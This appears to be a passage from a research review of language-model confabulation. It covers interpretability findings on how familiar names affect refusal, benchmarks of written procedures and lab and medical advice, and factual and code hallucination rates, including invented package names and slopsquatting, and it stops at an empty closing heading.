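Some of the evidence comes from artificially strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues added changes about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point. The Anthropic researchers also needed strong interventions, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also found that refusals fell sharply when they prevented the model from using the unknown-name feature, which is better evidence that the signal matters in normal use.

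*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activity that perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones but made refusal less likely for the invented names. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was mainly preparing to repeat the name, and this activity far outweighed the detection signal. A network can therefore contain a reliable sign that a name is invented without using it to refuse.

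Familiarity also differs from accuracy. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the question is in Arabic. Changing the familiarity features still affected its answer, even though the recalled fact was wrong. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a matter of degree and warns that a model that abstains when familiarity is low will abstain more often on obscure people and places, even when it knows the answer.

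### Is there a signal for knowing how?

Ferrando and colleagues caution that their features may be specific to factual recall. Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne (2025) ran the closest test of a broader signal in *No Answer Needed*. They trained probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to predict whether a model's answer would be right. The probes made this prediction after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia also worked on other kinds of factual questions, and its score was closely related to whether the model said "I don't know". The probe worked less well on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

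Other probes do detect some aspects of reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes predicted from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether its solution would be correct, even when the problems were equally difficult. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe identified whether conclusions followed logically about 90% of the time, although the model's own answers were right only half the time. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a model's internal activity indicated that a mathematics problem had no solution, but the model made up an answer anyway.

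These signals may have little in common with the one for facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that signs of whether a statement is true appear in early layers for factual statements, but develop through the late layers for arithmetic. Probes trained on other statements did no better than chance when checking a statement required counting the items in a list of more than two.

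A model may also need to know how much it has to recall. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on diaries by invented people, each with one to eight entries, and asked for all of a person's entries in order. Small models stopped after a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. With enough training data, models gave the right number more often as they got larger, and the larger models were no less accurate on longer diaries. Recalling the steps of a recipe is a similar task, but the diary entries were arbitrary facts that did not lead to a goal.

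No study seems to have found a procedural equivalent of the familiar-name mechanism, where a signal that the model knows how to do a task would switch off a default refusal. The reasoning probes cover mathematics and logic, and a probe's ability to predict errors does not show that the model uses the same information to decide whether to answer. Nobody appears to have looked for such a signal while a model writes household or technical instructions.

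If refusal depends mainly on unfamiliar names, it may do little to prevent invented steps. A request for a recipe often contains only common words. A question about an obscure setting in a popular program contains a familiar name, which could suppress the refusal as Karpathy's name did. The refusal mechanism also acts when the model begins its reply, but an invented menu name may not appear until several steps later.

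## How often written instructions contain errors that make them fail

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often the instructions that language models write for everyday tasks would fail. Inspecting a network does not show this. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, because instructions are much harder to mark than single facts.

### Why instructions are hard to score

Unlike a date, a recipe can have many good versions. A cook can chop the onions before or after heating the oil, for example. Older scoring methods compare an answer with a single reference text, so they mark down valid alternatives. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, measured this problem for a type of stomach surgery. Two surgeons wrote the rules its steps must follow, and the researchers assembled 191 sequences that obeyed the rules and 199 that broke them. A standard similarity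 measure accepted only 19% of the valid sequences.

Researchers also cannot test a recipe by running it, as they can a program. They often check factual text by splitting it into single statements and verifying each one, but this misses errors of order. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that each statement stayed true but the story became misleading. FActScore, a widely used method that checks statements one by one, scored 50.45 at telling the two versions apart, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Similarly, a recipe can include the correct steps "soak the lentils" and "steam the lentils" but fail because they are in the wrong order.

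Checking what an answer contains also reveals little about what it lacks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave language-model judges pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single fault. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on their design, when the fault was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would have achieved 50%. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts the note should contain and then looked for each one. A judge of instructions can use the steps of a reference procedure as such a list.

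### A test built from 7,000 web procedures

Chang and colleagues drew their web pages evenly from 14 topics, including food, law and transport. GPT-4.1 extracted the steps, and filters kept procedures with 5 to 15 steps. The researchers set aside 500 of the remaining procedures per topic as a test called How2Bench. For each procedure, a model receives the goal, a list of resources such as tools or ingredients, and the number of steps. It must write exactly that many steps, each in one short sentence.

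The judge compares the answer with the steps from the web page and lists every critical failure, meaning any departure that would keep the reader from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. Harmless differences, such as a different message on a pot meant as a gift, don't count. An answer passes only if the judge finds no critical failures.

People struggle to apply this definition consistently. Chang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In early trials alpha was 0.273, because some annotators marked every difference as critical and others missed obvious failures in fluent text. Better training and a qualification test raised alpha to 0.593. When annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha was 0.307.

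GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 83% of 200 answers. For the main results, Chang and colleagues used a smaller judge that they had trained to imitate GPT-5, which agreed with the majority on 80.5%. The results were as follows:

| Model | Procedures with no critical failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.0% |
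| OLMo-3.1-32B | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.2% |

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Four judges ranked the three leading models in the same order, but the pass rate for the same set of Qwen3-4B answers was 30% with the small judge, 27% with GPT-5 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The small judge flagged 79.6% of the answers that the annotators had failed, but also 18.6% of those they had passed. If the same rates held for GPT-5's answers, its measured failure rate of 32% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%, since 0.796 × 22% + 0.186 × 78% is about 32%. For OLMo-3-7B, the same correction would raise the rate from 70% to about 84%. Both estimates are rough because they depend on only 200 annotated answers.

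Longer procedures failed more often. Each additional step multiplied GPT-5's odds of passing by about 0.85, and the other models' odds by 0.74 to 0.81. At that rate, five more steps would lower GPT-5's chance of passing from 68% to about 48%. This is consistent with each step adding a new opportunity for error, although long procedures may also be harder in other ways. Pass rates also varied by subject. Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason first, passed 60% of the time on education and jobs but only 26% on industrial tasks.

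### A failed property sale

The apartment sale without the 30-day wait shows how small a critical failure can look. The left-hand column gives the steps from the web page and the right-hand column those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, both slightly shortened:

| Reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| 1. Prepare a notice to all co-owners with the terms of sale. | 1. Have a notary draft a notice of the sale for all co-owners. |
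| 2. Have a notary draw up a document with all the terms. | 2. Send it with a list of contents and keep the postal receipt. |
| 3. Send the document to each co-owner and obtain a receipt. | 3. Have the notary prepare the final sale agreement. |
| 4. Wait 30 days for co-owners to say whether they want to buy. | 4. Sign the agreement before the notary to transfer ownership. |
| 5. Sell the share to a third party. | 5. Collect the registered document and the final receipt. |

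Every step in the right-hand column is plausible, and a reader who doesn't know the law would have no reason to suspect a gap.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both passed. They told the seller to wait for the statutory period to end, but neither gave its length, which is 30 days. That was the detail they were most likely to get wrong, because the number is arbitrary, whereas the need to wait follows from the co-owners' right to buy first.

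### Does memorising the page help?

Chang and colleagues also scored versions of the OLMo models saved during training. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 learned the format of instructions early and kept getting better at writing instructions that work. In the first tenth of pretraining, the share of its answers with the wrong number of steps fell from 9.4% to 1.2%. That share then stayed between 0.6% and 2.2%, while the share of procedures without a critical failure rose from 17% to 32%.

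The score also rose during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller selection of text. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it doubled from 17.7% to 35.5%, and post-training added only five more points.

These gains could come from general knowledge or from memorised web pages. To find out, Chang and colleagues put source documents into the midtraining data 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times and tested the models on procedures from those documents. They measured memorisation by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means it is certain.

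| Times the document appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B: perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B: procedures passed | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| OLMo 3 32B: perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B: procedures passed | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

After ten exposures to the documents, the smaller model could predict them almost word for word, but its pass rate was only 2.5 points higher than with no exposure. All of that gain came from the first exposure.

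The models were trained on identical copies of a page, then tested with a rewritten goal instead of the page's opening. They may have stored the right steps in a form they could not retrieve from that goal. The same thing can happen with facts, as when Allen-Zhu and Li's model could recite identically worded biographies but answered few questions about them. The result therefore does not show that models learn procedures as general skills without needing to memorise them.

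The pass rate could also miss some learning, since a model might recall the correct oven temperature from the page and still fail because it left out a step. A fairer comparison would test the model on single facts from the same pages, such as the temperature, as well as on the whole procedure. The exposure test does show that repeating a page is a poor way to make a model write that page's instructions correctly.

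### Choosing, ordering and writing steps

A single pass rate does not show which skill a model lacks, so *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on several tasks using the same 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow. Subject experts co-wrote 96% of the source articles. Half of the procedures have four steps or fewer.

In the first two tasks, the model chooses the last step or a missing step from four options. In the third, it has to find a step that the researchers replaced with one from another procedure in the same category. In the fourth, it puts shuffled steps back in order, and in the fifth, it writes the next step. Separately, the model writes a full plan from the goal alone. A judge similar to Chang and colleagues' grades the next steps and the plans.

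| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 32B | Change on 2026 procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step | 75.7% | 78.8% | 62.7% | −1.4 |
| Choose a missing step | 73.6% | 78.2% | 30.5% | −0.5 |
| Find the wrong step | 66.5% | 71.1% | 57.3% | −0.6 |
| Restore the order | 63.0% | 58.7% | 48.6% | −8.3 |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 77.0% | 69.7% | −7.5 |
| Write a full plan | 92.1% | 84.5% | 73.8% | −16.2 |

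The last column gives the average change, in percentage points, across all 14 model configurations in the study.

Much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.1% on StepBench and GPT-5's 68.0% on How2Bench comes from differences between the tests. Qwen3 32B passed 46% of the time on How2Bench and 74% on StepBench. StepBench has shorter procedures and doesn't limit the number of steps or words a model can use.

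Most of the stronger models were weakest at ordering steps. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Even so, 92.1% of the plans it wrote passed.

One reason is that the ordering task accepts only the reference order, while a plan passes if it would work. Suppose a nine-step recipe contains two separate pairs of steps that a cook can do in either order. Four orders would work, and a model that chose among them at random would match the reference only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers for the longest procedures were usually close to the reference, with an average similarity of 77 out of 100. Some references may also be wrong. GPT-4.1 had removed unnecessary steps and rearranged others, and human annotators accepted only 81.5% of a sample of the results.

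Writing a plan is probably also easier because the model can choose steps whose order it knows. In the ordering task, it has to arrange steps that someone else wrote, which average only seven words each.

The judge may also overlook steps in the wrong order. In the surgical test by Li, Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rejected 97.1% of sequences containing steps that did not belong, but only 18.3% of those whose only fault was the order. One faulty sequence injected dye to check for leaks before clamping the bowel, which would have let the dye escape. ChatGPT accepted it because all the necessary steps were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 80.3% of the order errors, but it also rejected 38% of the valid sequences. The StepBench judge may do better because, unlike these models, it has a reference procedure to compare with, but the 92.1% could still include some plans with their steps in the wrong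 order.

The ordering score is still useful for comparing models, because models that restored the order more often also wrote more valid plans (rank correlation 0.96).

A model that could spot an invented step might remove it, so the ability to find wrong steps matters for confabulation. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the swapped step in a third of procedures, though it rarely wrote a plan that failed. Davidson and colleagues found that models could judge single facts before they could produce them, which is the opposite pattern. The comparison is loose because the StepBench task requires the model to pick out one step from the whole list, not just accept or reject a statement.

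### Procedures published in 2026

Models may have read the wikiHow articles during training. As a check, Rahmani and colleagues collected 214 procedures from articles created in 2026, after 11 of the 12 models were released. They could not establish that the articles also came after the release of the twelfth, GPT-5.6 Sol. They adjusted the comparison for differences in category and length.

The paper's summary emphasises stability. The ranking of the models was stable, and so were the results on the three tasks in which a model picks out a step, but every configuration did worse at ordering steps, writing the next step and writing full plans. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of valid plans fell by 15.7 points.

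Memorisation might explain this pattern, because a model that has never read an article can still pick a sensible step from four options but has to produce the details of a plan itself. However, in Chang and colleagues' exposure test, seeing the source pages raised the pass rate by about six points at most, so memorisation alone probably doesn't explain a fall of 16 points. The new procedures also have shorter goals, averaging 7.1 words instead of 10.6, so the model has to guess more of what the reader wants. When Rahmani and colleagues matched the two sets by goal length instead of procedure length, the average fall rose to 19.7 points, although few of the older goals were short enough for a good match.

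### Laboratory protocols and medical advice

Expert instructions contain more exact values than household ones, and mistakes in them have worse consequences. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published laboratory protocols with versions that working scientists had adapted for their own experiments. They used the differences to create 149 tasks in ordinary biology. In each task, a model has to help with a change to a protocol, and a good answer must account for how the change affects later steps. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task and its marking scheme.

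Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%, even though all of them could search the web. The models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse on tasks that required an expert's unwritten sense of which approach is best. These percentages are not comparable with the pass rates above, because an answer can lose marks and still work. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks and did not test the answers in a laboratory.

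They also did not measure how well human experts would do, and people make mistakes in protocols too. *LabCompiler* (2026) includes a test built from protocols by student teams in the iGEM biology competition, in which experts marked the students' errors.

Some models add irrelevant steps to medical instructions. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* describes three models' first-aid advice for heart attacks. All three added instructions for other emergencies, such as using an adrenaline injector for an allergic reaction or performing the Heimlich manoeuvre for choking. These steps are correct for those emergencies, but they could delay someone who needs to call an ambulance. The models probably applied a general first-aid pattern too widely.

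The instructions from Claude and Gemini also included the false claim that aspirin dissolves blood clots. This confabulated fact does not necessarily change what the patient does.

### How much of the failure is confabulation?

Chang and colleagues found several kinds of failure when they read through a small sample of answers, but they did not count how often each occurred. The examples below come from their work and from that of Rahmani and colleagues:

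| Failure | Example | Is it a confabulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A recipe for turning ordinary flour into cake flour has the reader sift it repeatedly but never add cornstarch. | No |
| Vagueness | Instructions for copying DNA call for an "optimized" heating program but give no temperatures or times. | No |
| Refusal | GPT-5 declines to give the steps for copying DNA. | No |
| Wrong choice | To blur the background in a Zoom call, the reader opens the right menu but then selects a replacement picture. | Probably not, since the option exists |
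| Contradiction | The reader cuts a board into five equal pieces, then stacks them from largest to smallest. | Possibly |
| Wrong value | A recipe soaks red lentils for 30 minutes where the reference soaks them for eight hours. | Only if the value is false |

The instructions for the StepBench judge include the lentil recipe as an example of a critical failure. Yet many cooks simmer red lentils without soaking them at all, and the failed recipe did simmer them until soft, so a departure from the reference is not always a false statement. The recipe's other fault was more serious, since the goal called for an oven and the recipe did not use one.

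Refusals further distort the measured error rate, because How2Bench scores a refusal the same as a made-up dangerous step. Vague answers are also hard to separate from acceptable ones. In the DNA example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed for not specifying its "optimized" program, while Claude Opus 4.5 passed with "appropriate cycling conditions", which is no more specific.

Several medical studies did count omissions and inventions separately, and omissions were more common:

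- In answers to patients' questions about bruised lungs, *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* attributes 25% of the deficiencies to hallucinations, including unsupported drug doses and guideline recommendations that do not exist. Omissions accounted for more.
- An audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one confabulation, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in.
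- Three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes, cited by Fox and colleagues, put omissions at 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

GPT-5 failed on 32% of How2Bench procedures. If confabulations caused a quarter of those failures, about 8% of its procedures would fail because of one. This is only an illustration, because the medical studies counted individual errors rather than failed answers, and the clinical notes summarised a record given to the model. A model that writes a recipe from memory has more gaps to fill and may invent more.

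The failure rate can also miss confabulations. A false explanation or an invented but harmless step does not stop the reader from reaching the goal, so the judge should not count it as a failure. How2Bench's design probably also reduces the number of inventions. Its format is one short sentence per step, which encourages models to leave out times and quantities. Its filters also removed procedures that depend on a particular product, organisation or program menu, because such details change and are hard to verify. Those procedures contain many of the arbitrary names and settings that models have to memorise.

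## Error rates for facts and for code compared

Code is full of names and settings of this kind, such as the packages a program installs, the functions it calls and the options it passes to them. It is also a procedure, a list of operations for a computer to carry out in order. Unlike a recipe's cooking time, a package name is easy to check, because a public registry either lists it or doesn't. Researchers can therefore count fabrications in code fairly reliably and compare the results with the rates for facts, which they measure in two main ways.

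### Short questions with the option to decline

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) measures factual errors with short questions that each have a single undisputed answer, and it counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Models that can search the web answer nearly all of its questions correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, and that about 3% of SimpleQA's entries may contain errors.

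*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test from the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. A guess improves the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the test launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

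Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions, and it seldom declined to answer those it could not get right.

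Models have improved a good deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54 around the start of November 2026, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly.

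A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer often enough. The small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. Accuracy and hallucination rate can also rise together. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These changes offset each other, so both models scored about 43.

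Even on this one test, the confabulation rate depends on the denominator. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions, 7% of those it answered either correctly or incorrectly, and 11% of those it did not answer correctly.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks longer answers one claim at a time, as FActScore does, but adds a web search. A language model extracts the claims, writes up to five Google queries for each, and decides whether the results support the claim.

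SAFE checks claims against only the short snippets that the search engine returns. It may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. The error rate also depends on the questions. Even without web access, the GPT-5 models had false-claim rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, but LongFact's topics are well documented online. And if the score is the share of claims that are true, a model can raise it by making fewer claims.

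### Invented packages

Programmers usually rely on packages downloaded from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names in all.

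When Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. Attackers can exploit the recurring names by registering one for a package of harmful code and waiting for programmers to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. The repetition also suggests that many inventions come from what a model has learned about package names rather than from chance in choosing the next word.

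The models in that study are now old. A newer study, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), tests whether models notice that a programming request can't be met. It counts an error as an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it relies on, and as a hallucination otherwise. For example, a sorting program that stops one item too early has a bug, but importing a module that was never written is a hallucination because debugging can't make the module exist.

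Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar ones that a program could. They tested 17 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. On the impossible requests, the models hallucinated 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were legitimate, such as correcting a misspelled package name. On the solvable requests, the models wrongly refused once in 1,547 answers.

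Some of the requests were impossible in theory. One asked for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream of data using a fixed amount of memory, which mathematicians have proved cannot be done. Others named something plausible that does not exist, such as the npm package express-fastrouter. The table shows how often models of different sizes hallucinated:

| Parameters | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
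|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at recognising names that nobody had used. This fits the distinction between rule-determined and arbitrary content. A model can work out from a general principle that a task is impossible, but no principle implies that express-fastrouter was never published. The fit is imperfect because the theoretical group also includes made-up algorithms with names like "Zeta-Gradient BFS", and a model may remember a famous theorem rather than work it out. Still, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, show a smaller difference of the same kind. The larger one hallucinated a little less on the theoretical requests (26% against 30%) but no less on the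 nonexistent names (80% against 79%).

When a user asked for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that does not exist, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least of the 17 models, attributed another fictional package to Microsoft. About 66% of the hallucinations were confident fabrications, meaning complete code with no caveat. In another 19%, the model warned that what the user asked for might not exist or be possible, then wrote the code anyway. These shares are approximate because the judge's labels for the type of behaviour matched the human labels only 67% of the time.

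Running the code would expose only some of these hallucinations. About 47% involved installing, importing or calling something that doesn't exist, so the program would fail. In another 43%, the code would run, but a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation made a false claim about it.

The 54% rate is weak evidence about everyday programming, because the user supplied the false name or impossible goal and the model only had to go along with it. Only 5% of answers to the solvable requests contained a hallucination. Dasu and colleagues also left out the leading closed models.

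### Four subjects in one benchmark

AA-Omniscience and *Refusing the Impossible* used different models and different kinds of questions, so their error rates cannot be used to judge whether models do worse on facts or on code. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard allows a better comparison because it tests the same models on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 for each subject except programming, which has 200. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model generates a follow-up question as the user, so every conversation has three answers.

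In law, research and medicine, the model had to cite a source for each factual claim. Fan and colleagues took up to five claims from each answer in 100 conversations per subject. Their judge, also a language model, searched for the source, read its full text where possible, and checked whether it existed as cited and supported the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if either check failed. On more than 120 claims about research papers, the judge matched two human annotators' agreed verdicts on content 87.9% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 92.5% of the time.

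Programming answers rarely cite sources, so there the judge reads the whole answer and looks for three things: commands to install packages that do not exist, imports that do not exist, and calls to functions or arguments that do not exist. One such error makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. These are some of the results:

| Model | Legal claims | Research claims | Medical claims | Programming answers |
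|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

Companies have since released stronger models, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures. Programming had the lowest error rate in 15 of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested. The exceptions were the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, which did better on legal claims.

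Web search reduced errors most in research and medicine. It also halved GPT-5.2's error rate in programming, but Claude Opus 4.5's rose slightly. Search mainly reduced errors in the references themselves. For GPT-5.2's research claims, the share with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. A model could therefore cite a real paper and still make up details about what it said.

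In programming, models similarly invented functions and arguments more often than packages or imports. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the names of packages and papers recur across the web, whereas the details of how a function behaves may appear only in its documentation. The singleton rate would also predict this pattern, although nobody counted how often these details occurred in the training data.

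### What happens as a conversation goes on

Hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the third in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' reliance on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. This is direct evidence that errors persist, but a rate near 4% is probably too low to explain the whole increase. Follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details.

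The error rate in programming conversations seems to fall because the tasks get narrower. A conversation might begin with a request to build a whole program and move on to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to invent names. So the opposite trends for facts and code do not show that models compound their mistakes in facts and correct them in procedures. To test that, researchers would have to keep the scope of the questions constant across turns.

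### Little-known subjects

High hallucination rates could mean that models fabricate freely, or only that obscure details are hard to get right. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions. Some concerned real but little-known items, such as works by artists shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were worded the same way but concerned artworks and papers that do not exist. The models hallucinated more about the real items and declined to answer more often when the item was fictional.

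Fan and colleagues suggest that a guess about an obscure item has a chance of being right because the training data contains some trace of the item, while it contains no trace of a fictional one. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers for a similar reason, as it recognised his name but could not recall the fact.

The programming results also suggest that rarity contributes to errors. In nearly every configuration, models made the fewest errors in Python, the most widely used of the four languages tested. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python answers, compared with 47.3% for R, 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whose rates ran from 29.3% to 35.0%.

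But a language's popularity doesn't fully explain the results for invented packages. JavaScript is at least as familiar to models as Rust or Go, yet Dasu and colleagues found that models accepted 94% of fictional npm packages, compared with 87% for Rust, 63% for both Go and Python, and 33% for fictional Java functions and classes. One possible reason is that npm contains so many small packages with descriptive names that almost any sensible name looks real. Models accepted only 14% of misspelled package names, which contain a visible error.

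Models often declined to describe a fictional painting but rarely refused to use a fictional package. This may be partly because the two studies tested mostly different models. The type of request may also matter. A question about a painting's dimensions asks only for the fact, so a model that lacks it has little else to offer. In a request for code, the package is only one detail, and the model can do the rest. Dasu and colleagues' comparison of requests supports this idea. Models hallucinated on 64% of impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, but on only 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. If the same holds outside programming, models may make things up more often when people ask for instructions than when they ask directly about a detail the instructions need.

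### Why the rates are hard to compare

HalluHard seems to suggest that models are more reliable with procedures than with facts, but its subjects only roughly separate the two. One of its programming questions asks for five Scala libraries that implement a certain method of synchronising computers, which is a request for names, much like asking for five papers on a subject. Some of its legal questions require a model to apply a rule, for example to decide whether a court should admit a witness's testimony. Medical guidelines contain both procedures for treating patients and facts about drugs.

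GPT-5.2's similar error rates for law and programming also use different units, with 33.5% being a share of legal claims and 32.2% a share of whole programming answers. If every legal answer contained five claims and the errors were independent, about 87% of legal answers would contain at least one error. If each programming answer used ten package and function names, an independent error rate of about 4% per name would produce errors in 32% of answers. The gap between the two fields would be smaller if errors clustered in the same answers.

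The checks are also stricter for facts. In the legal questions, a citation with one wrong detail, such as the year, counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim only partly supported by its source. In programming, the judge checks only whether the named things exist, so a program that calls real functions in the wrong order would pass.

Invented packages are better compared with invented references, because both are names that either exist or don't. By that standard, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 28.1% per research claim and 32.2% per programming answer. The programming rate would presumably be lower if Fan and colleagues had counted each name separately, so code probably still has the lower error rate, but the large gap between 75% and 32% no longer means much. The comparison is still uneven because a reference has authors, a title and a year to get right.

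Question difficulty can affect error rates more than any other factor, so the choice of questions could make models look more or less reliable on facts than on code. About 1% of GPT-5 models' claims on LongFact were false, but GPT-5 with reasoning had an error rate of 87.3% on HalluHard's research questions. Both tests measure factual claims in long answers, but HalluHard asks about more obscure material and requires the cited source to support each claim.

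A deeper problem with treating the programming rate as a rate for procedures is that all the errors Fan and colleagues count in code concern names, versions and arguments. Such details are arbitrary, so an invented package in a sound program is a factual error, even though the task is procedural. Fan and colleagues deliberately exclude faulty reasoning from their definition of hallucination, and Dasu and colleagues class a wrong step in a real algorithm as a bug. These studies show that models confabulate the arbitrary details of procedures, sometimes at high rates, but they do not measure how often models get the logic of the steps wrong.

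None of these studies compares facts and procedures that occur equally often in training data, which would be the fairest comparison. The citation counts in HalluHard and the choice of programming languages are only proxies for frequency. Researchers could run a matched test on OLMo, whose training data is public, by counting how often the data gives a function's correct argument or a person's birthday. They could then compare error rates for arguments and birthdays that have the same count and a similar number of plausible wrong answers. If confabulation depends on whether content is arbitrary, and not on whether it belongs to a procedure, the two rates should be close.

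## The difference between describing a procedure and carrying it out

A model can describe how to count letters and then miscount them, or name every package and function correctly and still fail at a coding task. Several studies measure this gap by asking a model to explain a method and then use it.

### Stating a rule without applying it

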